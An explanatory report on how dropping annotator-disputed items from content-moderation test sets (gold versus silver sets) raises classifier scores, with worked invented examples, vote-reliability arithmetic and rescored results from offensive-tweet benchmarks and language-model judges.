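# Gold and silver test sets in content moderation: how leaving out disputed examples raises classifier scores

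## How a moderation test set gets its labels

Content moderation is the work of finding posts, comments or messages that break a platform's rules and deciding what to do about them. Large platforms receive far more material than people can review, so they rely on classifiers, which are programs that label a piece of text or an image, usually as "harmful" or "safe", and often give it a score between 0 and 1. Companies that run chatbots use guard models, which are language models built to classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. To find out how good a classifier is, researchers run it on a test set, a collection of items that people have already labeled, and count how often its labels match theirs. Researchers publish some test sets, called benchmarks, so that others can compare classifiers on them.

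Annotators, the people who judge the items, often disagree, but a benchmark needs one correct answer (a reference label) for each item. Some benchmark makers remove the disputed items, while others keep them and use the majority's label. The same classifier usually scores higher when disputed items are removed, so this choice matters to anyone interpreting the score.

### From comment to reference label

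Dataset makers have to collect a comment before anyone can judge it. Harmful posts are rare, so dataset makers go looking for them. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, surveyed 135 hate-speech datasets and found 73 whose makers had searched for keywords or hashtags. Such a search would probably miss a comment like "Nice work, genius. Do us all a favour and never post again" under a local news story, because it contains no slur. The comment is more likely to be picked up by the makers of 26 other datasets, who collected whatever people wrote on pages or to accounts that attract abuse.

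The source of the posts also affects how often annotators disagree. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from four batches of 1,000 posts on the social network Bluesky. In a random batch, 2.7% of posts were unsafe and the two annotators disagreed on 31. Among posts that Bluesky had already moderated, 83.7% were unsafe and the annotators disagreed on 163. They disagreed on 120 posts in a batch of unmoderated posts that closely resembled the moderated ones, and on none in a batch from verified organisations.

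The next step is to write the instructions. Majumdar and colleagues had two annotators test Bluesky's official label definitions on 100 posts, discuss every disagreement and write a codebook with rules for awkward cases, such as artistic nudity or figurative violent language. The annotators then judged each post without seeing the surrounding thread. That matters a lot for the genius comment, which could be banter between friends. The comment's label also depends on the definition used. It arguably fits Bluesky's label for rudeness, which covers disrespectful comments "without constructive purpose", but it is plainly safe under a definition of hate speech that requires an attack on a protected group.

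The annotators then vote independently. Two or three votes per item are common, and some projects collect five or more. In *HateDay* (2024), a dataset meant to represent one day on Twitter, three annotators labelled each tweet. All three agreed on 93.4% of tweets, two of three agreed on another 6.4%, and all three differed on the remaining 0.2%. Unanimity was much rarer in the four moderation datasets examined in *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026), where annotators graded severity on four- or five-point scales. The unanimous share ranged from 36.3% down to 0.5%, and the lowest figure came from a dataset with about 32 annotators per message. The number of annotators explains part of the difference, because each extra vote is another chance for disagreement. If each annotator independently picks the more popular of two labels nine times in ten, three annotators will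 be unanimous on 73% of items and five on only 59%.

Say that two of three annotators mark the genius comment as harmful. The makers of the dataset now have several options:

- They can take the majority label. Wang and colleagues counted 48 datasets that do this.
- They can adjudicate, which means settling the split by discussion or by a further judge, usually a more expert one. In the survey, 27 datasets brought in additional annotators and eight held meetings.
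- They can exclude the comment, as the makers of nine datasets did. Wang and colleagues warn that this loses difficult and ambiguous cases and may reinforce bias.
- They can keep a soft label, the share of annotators who chose each answer, which here is 67% harmful. The developers of *Bielik Guard* (2026), a family of Polish safety classifiers, trained on such shares, but for scoring they still had to turn them into yes or no, at a threshold of 60%.

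Labeling does not always follow the documented procedure. *Same Output, Different Gold* (2026) examines a six-language benchmark that had two annotators and a planned third pass. On 10.6% of prompts, the two annotators disagreed and the third pass never happened. In 98.7% of those cases, the released label was the first annotator's, and users could not tell this from the released labels.

### Ten comments

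The table below shows an invented test set of ten comments, with votes from three annotators, A, B and C (H for harmful, S for safe). The last column gives the scores from an invented classifier, which flags any comment scoring 0.5 or above.

| No. | Comment | A | B | C | Majority label | Classifier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Great match last night, what a save. | S | S | S | safe | 0.02 |
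| 2 | Does anyone know when the library reopens? | S | S | S | safe | 0.05 |
| 3 | I think the council got this one wrong. | S | S | S | safe | 0.10 |
| 4 | This commute is killing me, I could murder a coffee. | S | S | S | safe | 0.55 |
| 5 | I know where you live and I will hurt you. | H | H | H | harmful | 0.97 |
| 6 | People from that country are vermin. | H | H | H | harmful | 0.91 |
| 7 | Nice work, genius. Do us all a favour and never post again. | H | H | S | harmful | 0.40 |
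| 8 | Somebody should teach that referee a lesson he won't forget. | H | S | H | harmful | 0.70 |
| 9 | Only an idiot would vote for this mayor. | H | S | S | safe | 0.65 |
| 10 | Typical of that part of town, isn't it? | S | S | H | safe | 0.20 |

Comments 1 to 6 are unanimous items, on which every annotator gave the same label. Comments 7 to 10 are split-vote items, on which at least one annotator differed from the others. Their agreement level, the number of annotators who chose the majority label, is 2 of 3.

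From here on, a gold test set contains only unanimous items, so the gold version of this set has six comments. A silver test set contains every item with a majority label, whether the vote was unanimous or split, so the silver version has all ten. An item that gets three different answers from three annotators has no majority label and belongs to neither set. The gold–silver gap is a classifier's score on the gold set minus its score on the silver set.

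### Other meanings of gold and silver

These definitions are far from universal, and "gold" often means little more than a trusted human label. *HATECHECK* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) contains thousands of short test sentences for hate-speech detectors, each with the gold label its writers intended. Five annotators then checked each label, and the team dropped the few cases with weak agreement. In *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, a third person settles disputes between two experts, and the result is a gold label. Its gold labels therefore cover the disputed items that a gold set, as defined here, leaves out.

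"Silver" most often means that a machine did the labelling. This use goes back at least to the CALBC project in biomedical text mining (*Assessment of NER solutions against the first and second CALBC Silver Standard*). The project's partners ran their automatic annotation systems over 150,000 abstracts and merged the results. Mohseni and Spanakis (2026), in *Legal Guidance in the Wild*, still use "silver" this way, for the labels that GPT-5.6 Sol gave to 2,122 chatbot conversations, and reserve "gold" for 200 conversations that two people reviewed. The silver part of *CroissantMiner* (2026), a project on dataset descriptions, likewise consists of AI-generated records with no human review.

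Some papers use the terms more as this report does. In *iTAG* (2026), which concerns cause-and-effect relations in text, the "silver-standard" is a simple majority among eleven human experts. *ParallelPARC* (2024), a dataset of analogies, mixes the conventions, since a gold positive needs all three annotators to agree but silver comes from a model. The nearest precedent may be *Good Debt or Bad Debt* (2013), a collection of financial sentences with five to eight annotations each. It comes in four versions, for annotator agreement of 100%, more than 75%, more than 66% and more than 50%. By this report's definitions, the first is a gold set and the last is a silver set, although the paper also describes the last as a gold standard. "Silver" could instead mean only the split-vote items, in which case the two sets would not overlap and the gap between them would be much wider.

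No moderation benchmark appears to publish both gold and silver sets under those names in the sense given above, but some test sets are gold sets without the name. For one of the classifiers in *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023), two people rated 200 tweets, and the test set includes only the 127 on which they agreed. Some benchmarks include enough information for a user to build both versions. The data card of *ModerationBench*, the Bluesky benchmark from Majumdar and colleagues, lists an "agreed" field that is true for unanimous posts and false where a tiebreaker was used. Filtering on that field gives only an approximate gold set, because the two annotators settled 21 of their 31 disputes over random posts by discussion, and the card has no separate entry for those. The card also describes three annotators per post, while the paper describes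 two, with a third for disputes.

### Scoring the classifier

On the silver version of the ten comments, the classifier flags numbers 4, 5, 6, 8 and 9. It gets 4, 7 and 9 wrong, so its accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the reference label, is 7 out of 10.

Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful according to the reference labels, here three of five, or 0.60. Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier catches. It catches three of four, missing the sarcastic number 7, so recall is 0.75. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.67. F1 is closer to the lower of the two values, so a classifier cannot get a good F1 by flagging everything or almost nothing.

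Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the score from the same calculation with "safe" as the class to find. The second score here is 0.73, so the average is 0.70. Each class counts equally, however rare it is.

ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. Four harmful and six safe comments make 24 pairs, and the classifier puts 22 of them in the right order. The other two pairs both involve comment 7, which scores below the coffee comment and the one about the mayor. AUC is therefore 22/24, or about 0.92.

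| Metric | Silver (10 comments) | Gold (6 comments) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Recall | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| ROC AUC | 0.92 | 1.00 |

Every score is higher on the gold version because the classifier mislabels two of the four split-vote comments but only one of the six unanimous ones. The gold–silver gap in accuracy is 0.13.

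Real test sets are rarely this balanced, and the choice of metric matters more when they aren't. In the random batch from Majumdar and colleagues, a classifier that never flagged anything would be 97.3% accurate. Bluesky's own moderation system raised no false alarms on that batch (a precision of 1.00), but its recall was 0.12 and its F1 only 0.22.

### Agreement beyond chance

Annotators A and B gave the same label to eight of the ten comments. A labeled five comments "harmful" and B labeled three. If both had labeled at random at these rates, they would have agreed on "harmful" 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% of the time and on "safe" 0.5 × 0.7 = 35% of the time, for a total of 50%. Cohen's kappa measures how far their actual agreement exceeded this chance level, as a fraction of the most it could have: (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. Fleiss' kappa is a similar measure for more than two annotators.

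Krippendorff's alpha uses the same reasoning but also handles missing votes, which helps when each annotator sees only part of the data. Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2026) explain in *Rethinking Ground Truth* that 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and negative values mean systematic disagreement. They use 0.667 as the threshold for reliable labels. In their data on German TikTok posts about a state election, alpha was 0.81 for whether a post was political but only 0.48 for whether it was intolerant. For the ten invented comments, alpha across all three annotators is 0.46.

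Because kappa corrects for chance agreement, it can be lower even where raw agreement is higher. In *SalamahBench*, two experts agreed on 85.83% of labels for whether a response was safe, with a kappa of 0.714. They agreed on 90.83% of labels for whether the response was a refusal, but with a kappa of only 0.669. Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement gives about 50% on safety and about 72% on refusals, where one answer was much more common. Mohseni and Spanakis report a wider gap, with 94.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.561.

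Kappa is therefore a poor guide to how many items a gold set will lose, which depends on the raw rate of disagreement. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), annotators labelling tweets for scams had an average kappa of 0.25 across languages, although their raw agreement exceeded 97%. A gold version would drop very few of those tweets. But even a small number of dropped items can include much of the harmful material. In the random Bluesky batch, the 31 disputed posts outnumber the 27 unsafe ones. If even ten of the 31 ended up with an unsafe label, excluding the disputed posts would remove more than a third of the unsafe posts in the test.

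The size of a gold set also depends on whether one counts the votes before or after the annotators discuss them. In *Benchmark on Peer Review Toxic Detection* (2025), whose test set keeps only sentences on which the annotators agreed, discussion raised kappa between two annotators from 0.60 to 0.92. Counting the votes before that discussion would have produced a smaller gold set.

### Training data and test data

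Dataset makers can exclude examples with split votes from the training set, the test set, or both. The gold–silver gap concerns only exclusion from the test set. Researchers measure it by scoring the same classifier on two versions of that set.

Cleaning the training data changes the classifier itself, and there can be good reasons for it. Three language models labelled the texts for *LionGuard* (2024), a moderation classifier for localised content. Its developers trained on labels that marked a text unsafe only when all three models agreed it was, because these were more accurate than labels based on a two-of-three majority.

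Stricter agreement requirements do not always improve a classifier. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021), a study of offensive language, varied annotator agreement separately in the training and test data. Adding mildly ambiguous examples to an unambiguous training set raised F1 on the most ambiguous test items from 0.552 to 0.574.

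## Why dropping split votes raises the score: the arithmetic

A silver test set mixes unanimous and split-vote items, so a classifier's accuracy on it is a weighted average of its accuracy on the two groups. If u is the share of unanimous items, then

silver accuracy = u × (accuracy on unanimous items) + (1 − u) × (accuracy on split-vote items).

The gold set contains only the unanimous items. Subtracting silver accuracy from gold accuracy leaves

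gold–silver gap = (1 − u) × (accuracy on unanimous items − accuracy on split-vote items).

Six of the ten invented comments are unanimous, so u is 0.6. The classifier gets five of those six right but only two of the other four. The gap is 0.4 × (0.83 − 0.50) = 0.13, as before.

The gap alone doesn't show how many items had split votes or how much worse the classifier did on them. A gap of two points could mean that 4% of the items had split votes and the classifier scored 50 points lower on them than on the rest, or that 40% had split votes and it scored five points lower. A reader who also knows u can tell these cases apart.

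*AraCrypto-ML* (2026), a corpus of Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency, gives a real example, although its task is not moderation and a third annotator settled the disputes. A language model's labels matched the reference labels on 85.2% of the 601 posts where the first two annotators had agreed, but on only 43.9% of the 387 where they had disagreed. The model scores 69.0% over all 988 posts, so dropping the disputed 39% would raise its score by 16.2 percentage points without any change to the model.

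Overall F1 is an average of the F1 scores for each group, weighted by the number of items the classifier flagged plus the number that are harmful. In the ten comments, F1 is 0.80 on the unanimous items, which have a weight of five, and 0.50 on the others, which have a weight of four, so overall F1 is (5 × 0.80 + 4 × 0.50) ÷ 9 = 0.67. Weighting by the groups' shares of items, 0.6 and 0.4, would incorrectly give 0.68. Safe items that the classifier doesn't flag have no weight, so when harm is rare, a few disputed items can make up much of the total weight. In the random batch of 1,000 Bluesky posts, dropping the 31 disputed ones could raise accuracy by at most 3.1 points, but it could change F1 much more.

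ROC AUC is even harder to break down by group because it compares pairs of comments. Half of the 24 pairs in the example contain one unanimous and one split-vote comment, so the AUCs of the two groups do not determine the silver AUC.

### How reliable is a 2–1 vote?

A classifier might score worse on split-vote items for two reasons. The items may be harder, so it makes more mistakes. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, object to filtering out disputed items partly because this "removes the most challenging items". The labels may also be less reliable, because three annotators are a tiny sample and two of them can easily outvote a third who holds the more common opinion. A classifier that gives the more common answer is then marked wrong.

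A simple model of voting shows how much the second reason can matter. Suppose that a share p of all potential annotators, more than half, would give the same answer to a comment, and call that answer the population's view. Three annotators drawn at random vote independently, each picking the population's view with probability p.

A 2–1 vote for the population's view can happen in three ways, depending on who dissents, each with probability p²(1 − p). A 2–1 vote against it can also happen in three ways, each with probability p(1 − p)². The chance that a 2–1 majority matches the population's view is therefore 3p²(1 − p) / [3p²(1 − p) + 3p(1 − p)²], which simplifies to p. So a 2–1 majority is exactly as reliable as a single annotator, because the dissenting vote cancels one of the other two.

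If each rater independently has probability p of sharing the population's view, a 2–1 label matches that view with probability p, and a 3–0 label matches it with probability p³ ÷ (p³ + (1 − p)³). When p is 0.8, these probabilities are 80% and 98.5%.

Both results are cases of a formula by Condorcet, which *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* (List, 2004) discusses in terms of juries. If each juror is right with probability p, and guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, a majority is right with probability pᵐ ÷ (pᵐ + (1 − p)ᵐ), where m is the number of votes for the majority minus the number against. For a given p, the probability depends only on this margin, so a jury of 1,000 that splits 507 to 493, a margin of 14, is slightly more likely to be right than a unanimous jury of 12.

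Suppose a test set has 1,000 comments, half of them clear (p = 0.95) and half borderline (p = 0.6). The table shows how the votes turn out when each comment gets three, and how often the majority label matches the population's view.

| | Clear | Borderline | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments in the silver set | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Labels that match the population's view | 99.3% | 64.8% | 82.0% |
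| Unanimous comments (the gold set) | 429 | 140 | 569 |
| Labels that match the population's view | 100.0% | 77.1% | 94.4% |
| Split-vote comments | 71 | 360 | 431 |
| Labels that match the population's view | 95.0% | 60.0% | 65.8% |

Suppose a classifier gives the population's view on every comment, and so makes no mistakes by that standard. It still scores only 94.4% on the gold set, 82.0% on the silver set and 65.8% on the split-vote comments. The 12.3-point gap between the gold and silver sets comes entirely from the labels, so a gap need not reflect any weakness in the classifier.

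A classifier can of course be worse at borderline comments, but the gap between its gold and silver scores doesn't show whether it is. Suppose one classifier gives the population's view on 90% of comments, clear and borderline alike. Against the three-vote labels, it scores 85.5% on gold and 75.6% on silver, a gap of 9.9 points. Suppose a second classifier is always right about clear comments but right about only 65% of borderline ones, and is scored against labels corrected by polling the whole population. The original three votes still decide which comments count as unanimous. This classifier scores 91.4% on gold and 82.5% on silver, a gap of 8.9 points. The two gaps are nearly the same, although only the second classifier has particular trouble with borderline comments. Telling the two classifiers apart requires better labels for the disputed comments, for example from many more annotators.

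Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009), in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, use a starker model, in which annotators always agree on easy items and toss a coin on hard ones. If 800 of 1,000 items are easy, three annotators will agree by chance on about 50 of the 200 hard ones. A classifier that is perfect on the easy items will then score, on average, 97% on the gold set, 90% on the silver set, and no better than 50% on the split-vote items. They argue that researchers should test only on agreed items and publish an estimate of how many of those agreements are due to chance, because nobody can yet determine the correct label of a hard item and scoring algorithms on it is therefore unfair. By contrast, Gordon and colleagues point out that a deployed moderation classifier will still receive the disputed comments and has to do something with them.

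### Annotators who are not interchangeable

Real annotators differ in lasting ways, but the vote model assumes that they are independent and interchangeable. For *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026), native speakers judged whether 6,731 Arabic YouTube comments were sexist, with the same three people judging every comment in a given dialect. One of the three Moroccan annotators called 33.2% of the Moroccan comments sexist and another called 55.3% sexist, so those two must have disagreed on at least 22.1% of them. Votes were split on 34.8% of the Moroccan comments, so this one difference accounts for nearly two thirds of the split votes.

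Carelessness is unlikely to explain the split votes. All nine annotators got at least 95.3% of the hidden check items right, and Bazaid and Zubiaga suggest that they may have had different thresholds for calling something sexist. The check items were clear cases, though, so they could not measure anyone's threshold.

The annotators were also fairly consistent with themselves. When they saw a comment again in a later batch, they repeated their earlier label 93.4% of the time on average and reversed it 6.6% of the time. Different annotators disagreed with each other more than three times as often. In the dataset, 34.1% of comments had split votes, which implies that two annotators disagreed on about 23% of comments. If the split votes came from random labeling, annotators would contradict themselves about as often as they contradicted each other. The 6.6% figure is rough because only 96 comments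 were repeated.

The model still holds if a fresh random sample of people judges each comment, because p can stand for the share of people who hold an opinion as well as for the chance that someone avoids a slip. It fails when the annotators are a skewed sample. Suppose 70% of people consider a joke harmless and 30%, all from one community, consider it an insult. With p = 0.7, the formula puts the reliability of a unanimous vote at 93%. But if all three annotators come from that community, they will always vote 3–0 for "harmful", contradicting the majority view. The gold set will keep the joke with a label that is wrong by that standard, and the error can't be detected from the votes.

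The rate of unanimity also depends on who votes. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes two datasets. For one of them, the researchers recruited raters in the United States to judge the safety of 350 chatbot conversations, and kept the ratings of 104 people who had each judged all of them. Members of some ethnic groups agreed with one another significantly more than members of others did. A project that recruited raters from a high-agreement group would get a larger gold set from the same conversations.

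Differences of this kind do not average out over a large test set either, because the same people vote on many items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) criticizes earlier studies of how many annotations a test set needs because they treated votes on different items as independent.

Shared errors are easiest to measure in panels of language models, which some dataset makers now use instead of people, as the LionGuard developers did for their training labels. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged the same items, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items in the whole set would have been less than one. The study estimates that the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a different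 panel of ten models is equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, even when all ten agree, and found that varying the model family or the prompt style did not remove the shared errors. Human annotators may be less alike than these models, but I know of no reason to expect full independence from people who read the same instructions and examples.

### Harmful items disappear faster

Dropping split votes can also change how much of the test set is harmful. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, had three or more people sort each of about 25,000 tweets into hate speech, merely offensive language, or neither. A majority of coders labelled 5% of the tweets hate speech, but they unanimously chose that label for only 1.3%.

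| Label | By majority | Unanimous | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 5% | 1.3% | 26% |
| Offensive language | 76% | 53% | 70% |
| Neither | 16.6% | 11.8% | 71% |

A gold version would keep about two thirds of the tweets but only a quarter of the hate speech, so hate speech would fall from 5% to 2% of the tweets.

Part of the explanation is probably that coders disagree about where offensive language ends and hate speech begins. But a rare label would lose more items even if every item were equally hard. List shows this with a more general version of Condorcet's formula, which accounts for how likely each answer was before anyone voted. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 comments are harmful in the population's view, and that p is 0.9 for every comment. About 12 of the 50 harmful comments will get a 2–1 vote for "harmful", but so will about 26 of the 950 safe ones, because there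 are so many more of them. A 2–1 vote for "harmful" is therefore right only about a third of the time, although 2–1 votes as a whole are right 90% of the time. Split votes produce half of the "harmful" labels and only a quarter of the "safe" ones.

Davidson and colleagues saw signs of such slips in their data. Among the tweets that coders had labeled hate speech, those the classifier most confidently classified as merely offensive seemed to the researchers "genuinely less hateful" and perhaps mislabeled. They suspected that the coders had skimmed these tweets and reacted to single words.

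F1 falls when a smaller share of the items is harmful. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of harmful items and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, on both versions of a test set. If 30% of the silver set is harmful, precision and F1 are both about 0.89. If only 19% of the gold set is harmful, there are fewer correct flags for each false alarm, so precision falls to 0.81 and F1 to 0.85. Accuracy barely changes, from 93.5% to 94.1%. With the shares from the Davidson tweets, 5% and 2%, the same classifier's F1 would fall from 0.63 to 0.41.

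This effect works against the usual gold–silver gap and can hide part of it. Suppose the classifier is more accurate on unanimous items, so that on the gold set it catches 95% of harmful items and wrongly flags only 3% of safe ones. Its F1 rises from 0.89 on silver to 0.91 on gold, but it would have reached 0.94 if the gold set had kept the original 30% share of harmful items. Someone who compares only the two F1 scores would miss more than half of the improvement. Recall and the false-alarm rate do not have this problem, because each is calculated within a single class, and neither does ROC AUC.

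The balance often changes less than it does in the Davidson tweets. In the Arabic comments that Bazaid and Zubiaga collected, 42.3% are sexist by majority vote, compared with about 37% of the comments with unanimous votes. They had oversampled comments that a language model had classified as sexist, so the sexist label was never rare.

### Three votes and ten votes

Unanimous votes become rarer as annotators are added, especially on borderline comments. The next table uses the same 1,000 invented comments, half clear and half borderline, and the same classifier, which always gives the population's view. Only the number of annotators changes.

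| Annotators per comment | Unanimous comments | Borderline share of the gold set | Gold accuracy | Silver accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 56.9% | 24.6% | 94.4% | 82.0% |
| 5 | 43.1% | 10.2% | 98.8% | 84.1% |
| 10 | 30.2% | 1.0% | over 99.9% | 90.8% |

With three annotators, almost a quarter of the gold set consists of borderline comments on which all three happened to agree, but with ten annotators hardly any of it does. The gap rises from 12.3 points to 14.7 and then falls to 9.2, although the comments and the classifier stay the same. Ties cause some of that fall, because with ten annotators about one comment in ten splits 5–5, has no majority label and drops out of the silver set too.

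Beigman Klebanov and Beigman calculated a similar effect for their coin-toss model. If two annotators agree on 900 of 1,000 items, up to 13.8% of those 900 could be chance agreements, at 95% confidence. A third annotator would lower that to 7.7%.

Projects with many annotators can't reasonably require unanimity. If 104 people judge a comment and each has a 95% chance of giving the usual answer, they will all agree about once in 200 comments. Gordon and colleagues mention CREDBANK, a dataset in which people judged whether reported events had really happened. More than 70% of annotators agreed on about three quarters of the events, but all of them agreed on only 2%.

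A test set can instead tolerate some dissent. HATECHECK (Röttger et al.) kept a test sentence if at least four of five annotators confirmed its label. By Condorcet's formula, a 4–1 vote is as reliable as a 3–0 vote because both have a margin of three. A gold set that requires unanimity would still drop the 4–1 items and keep the 3–0 items.

But that equivalence holds only between comments with the same p, and a dissenting vote suggests that p is low. In the invented test set, most 4–1 votes come from borderline comments, and their labels match the population's view 85.8% of the time, compared with 94.4% for 3–0 votes.

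The strictness of the filter can vary even within one dataset. Davidson and colleagues had at least three people code each tweet, so a tweet with extra coders would need more people to agree before it could enter a gold set than a tweet with only three.

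## Classifiers scored at each level of agreement

The size of the gap depends on how badly classifiers do on split-vote items and how many of those items a test set contains. Most direct measurements come from one collection of 10,753 tweets with five votes each. Researchers have tested several generations of classifiers on it since 2021, so the results also give some idea of whether better models narrow the gap.

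### A balanced experiment

For *Agreeing to Disagree*, five researchers in Trento began with 400,000 English tweets from 2020 about Covid-19, the US presidential election and the Black Lives Matter movement. Because a random sample might have contained very few disputed or offensive tweets, they first used five slightly different versions of BERT, a small language model that researchers often train as a classifier, to label every tweet as offensive or not. All five versions agreed on about 92% of the tweets. For each topic, the team then picked 1,300 tweets on which all five agreed, 1,300 on which they split 4–1 and 1,300 on which they split 3–2. The majority label was "offensive" for half of each group.

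Five native English speakers from the United States then judged each tweet through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Every batch included one tweet that three linguists had already labeled unanimously. The team discarded any batch in which the annotator mislabeled that tweet, and all work by annotators who scored below 70% on these checks. They then removed tweets that no longer had five judgments, which left 10,753.

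| Agreement level | Tweets | Share of tweets | Offensive by majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 4,535 | 42.2% | 19.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 3,156 | 29.3% | 35.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 3,062 | 28.5% | 45.4% |

Offensive tweets are more than twice as common among the 3–2 votes as among the unanimous ones. That difference alone would change F1, so the team balanced the data first. They set aside a quarter of the tweets for testing and cut the sets down to represent every agreement level equally. The training set for each level had 900 tweets, 300 per topic, half of them offensive.

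The balancing rules out three explanations for a lower F1 on the 3–2 tweets: a different share of offensive tweets, a concentration in a difficult topic, and unequal numbers of BERT training examples from each level. Bad labels could still explain it, since a 3–2 vote, like a 2–1 vote, is only as reliable as a single annotator in the simple voting model.

| Training tweets | F1, 5 of 5 | F1, 4 of 5 | F1, 3 of 5 | F1, whole test set |
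|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 with 5 of 5 or 4 of 5 | 0.860 | 0.768 | 0.574 | 0.755 |
| 900 with 5 of 5 | 0.847 | 0.763 | 0.552 | 0.746 |
| 900 with 3 of 5 | 0.662 | 0.639 | 0.567 | 0.639 |

Random guessing would give an F1 of about 0.50 on a balanced set, so even the best of these classifiers did only a little better than chance on the 3–2 tweets. A lack of 3–2 tweets in training doesn't seem to be the reason. The best classifier was trained without any, but the one trained only on 3–2 tweets scored no higher on them.

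The gap between gold and silver scores is 0.105 for the best classifier and 0.023 for the one trained on tweets that split the annotators 3–2. The second gap is small because that classifier scores poorly at every level of agreement, even on tweets where all five annotators agreed, so a small gap is not evidence that a classifier is good.

### Clean training data and clean test data

BERT scored lower when it was trained on disputed tweets, which could easily lead a developer to conclude that they are bad data. Its F1 was 0.746 after training on 900 unanimous tweets and 0.639 after training on 900 with 3–2 votes. A version trained only on an older, general collection of abusive tweets got 0.667, so training on the 3–2 tweets was worse than using no tweets on these topics. Adding the 3–2 tweets to the 1,800 clearer ones lowered F1 from 0.755 to 0.745. The gap between unanimous and 3–2 tweets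 was wider when the team trained on two topics and tested on the third, with scores of 0.719 and 0.567.

Developers can discard training examples that make a classifier worse, but that doesn't justify filtering the test set, because the platform still has to handle the hard-to-classify posts its users write.

On unanimous test tweets, BERT scored 0.185 higher when trained on unanimous tweets than when trained on 3–2 tweets. On 3–2 test tweets, it scored 0.015 lower. A gold test set would have shown only the first difference. The 3–2 labels still have some value for training, since BERT did even worse when the team replaced them with random labels.

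### Rescoring a public competition

An F1 of about 0.75 looked low in 2021, because most English entries in OffensEval 2020, a public competition to detect offensive tweets, had scored above 0.90. The Trento team suspected that the competition's test set contained few disputed tweets. To check, they drew 1,173 of its tweets at random, 30% of the total, and collected five new votes on each. The instructions were nearly the same as before, except that profanity now counted as offensive, as it had in OffensEval. They then rescored 81 of the 85 entries at each agreement level, leaving out the four weakest.

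| Agreement level | Tweets in the sample | Share of the sample | Estimated share of the 400,000 tweets | Average F1 of 81 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 887 | 75.6% | 68.5% | 0.915 |
| 4 of 5 | 173 | 14.8% | 19.1% | 0.817 |
| 3 of 5 | 113 | 9.6% | 12.4% | 0.656 |

These were 81 separate entries, and the fall is similar to BERT's. The difference in label balance probably hides some of the fall, because F1 tends to be higher when offensive tweets are more common. Only 15% of the unanimous tweets in the sample were offensive, compared with 52% of the 3–2 tweets.

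The majority of the new votes disagreed with OffensEval's official label on 75 tweets, half of which were 3–2 tweets. About a third of all the 3–2 tweets changed label, compared with 3 or 4% of the rest. An entry that matched one set of labels perfectly would therefore have been wrong on about a third of the 3–2 tweets when scored against the other.

*Agreeing to Disagree* concludes that the best entries scored so well because most of the test tweets were easy, and that benchmarks should include more hard cases. Its explanation for the high scores holds up fairly well. If each level of agreement had supplied a third of the tweets, these entries would have scored roughly 0.80, the plain average of their three F1 scores. That is closer to BERT's 0.75 than to 0.90. Something else must explain the rest of the gap, because the entries also beat BERT on unanimous tweets, by 0.915 to 0.860. One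 possible explanation is how the team chose its tweets. The five versions of BERT had disagreed on two thirds of them, so the collection had many tweets that are hard for BERT as well as for people.

But a test set with few disputed tweets may resemble what moderators see. The team used the relationship between BERT's votes and human votes in the annotated sample to estimate how annotators would have voted on all 400,000 tweets. They put the unanimous share at 68.5%, not far below OffensEval's 75.6%, and suggested that a low share of disputes might be natural for Twitter. If so, OffensEval was a reasonably fair test of average performance, and the team's own collection, where 58% of tweets have split votes, is much harder than real traffic.

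Among the offensive tweets in the OffensEval sample, 45% had unanimous votes and 20% had 3–2 votes, while the team's estimates for the 400,000 tweets imply 30% and 39%. So most tweets are easy, but most offensive tweets may not be. OffensEval had an unusually large share of blatantly offensive tweets, perhaps partly because all profanity counted as offensive. This difference among offensive tweets supports the call for harder test sets better than the overall mix does, since F1 depends heavily on the offensive tweets.

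The estimate is rough, however. Tweets that all five versions of BERT classified as inoffensive appear to make up most of the 400,000, but the annotated sample contained only 1,925 of them, of which 74 were labeled offensive. The estimated number of offensive tweets in the whole pool depends a lot on how annotators happened to vote on those 74.

### Language models on the same tweets

Lu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?*, tested twelve language models on all 10,753 tweets, giving them instructions but no examples. *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains*, a 2025 study of how trained classifiers arrange texts internally, reports results for six smaller models trained on part of the collection and tested on another 3,057 tweets. The table gives accuracy for some models from each study.

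| Classifier | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | All tweets | Gold–silver gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM, trained on the collection | 94.2% | 79.0% | 60.0% | 80.1% | 14.1 |
| RoBERTa-Large, trained on the collection | 95.4% | 82.2% | 61.5% | 82.0% | 13.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.0% | 62.4% | 54.3% | 67.1% | 11.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 85.6% | 68.2% | 55.2% | 71.8% | 13.7 |
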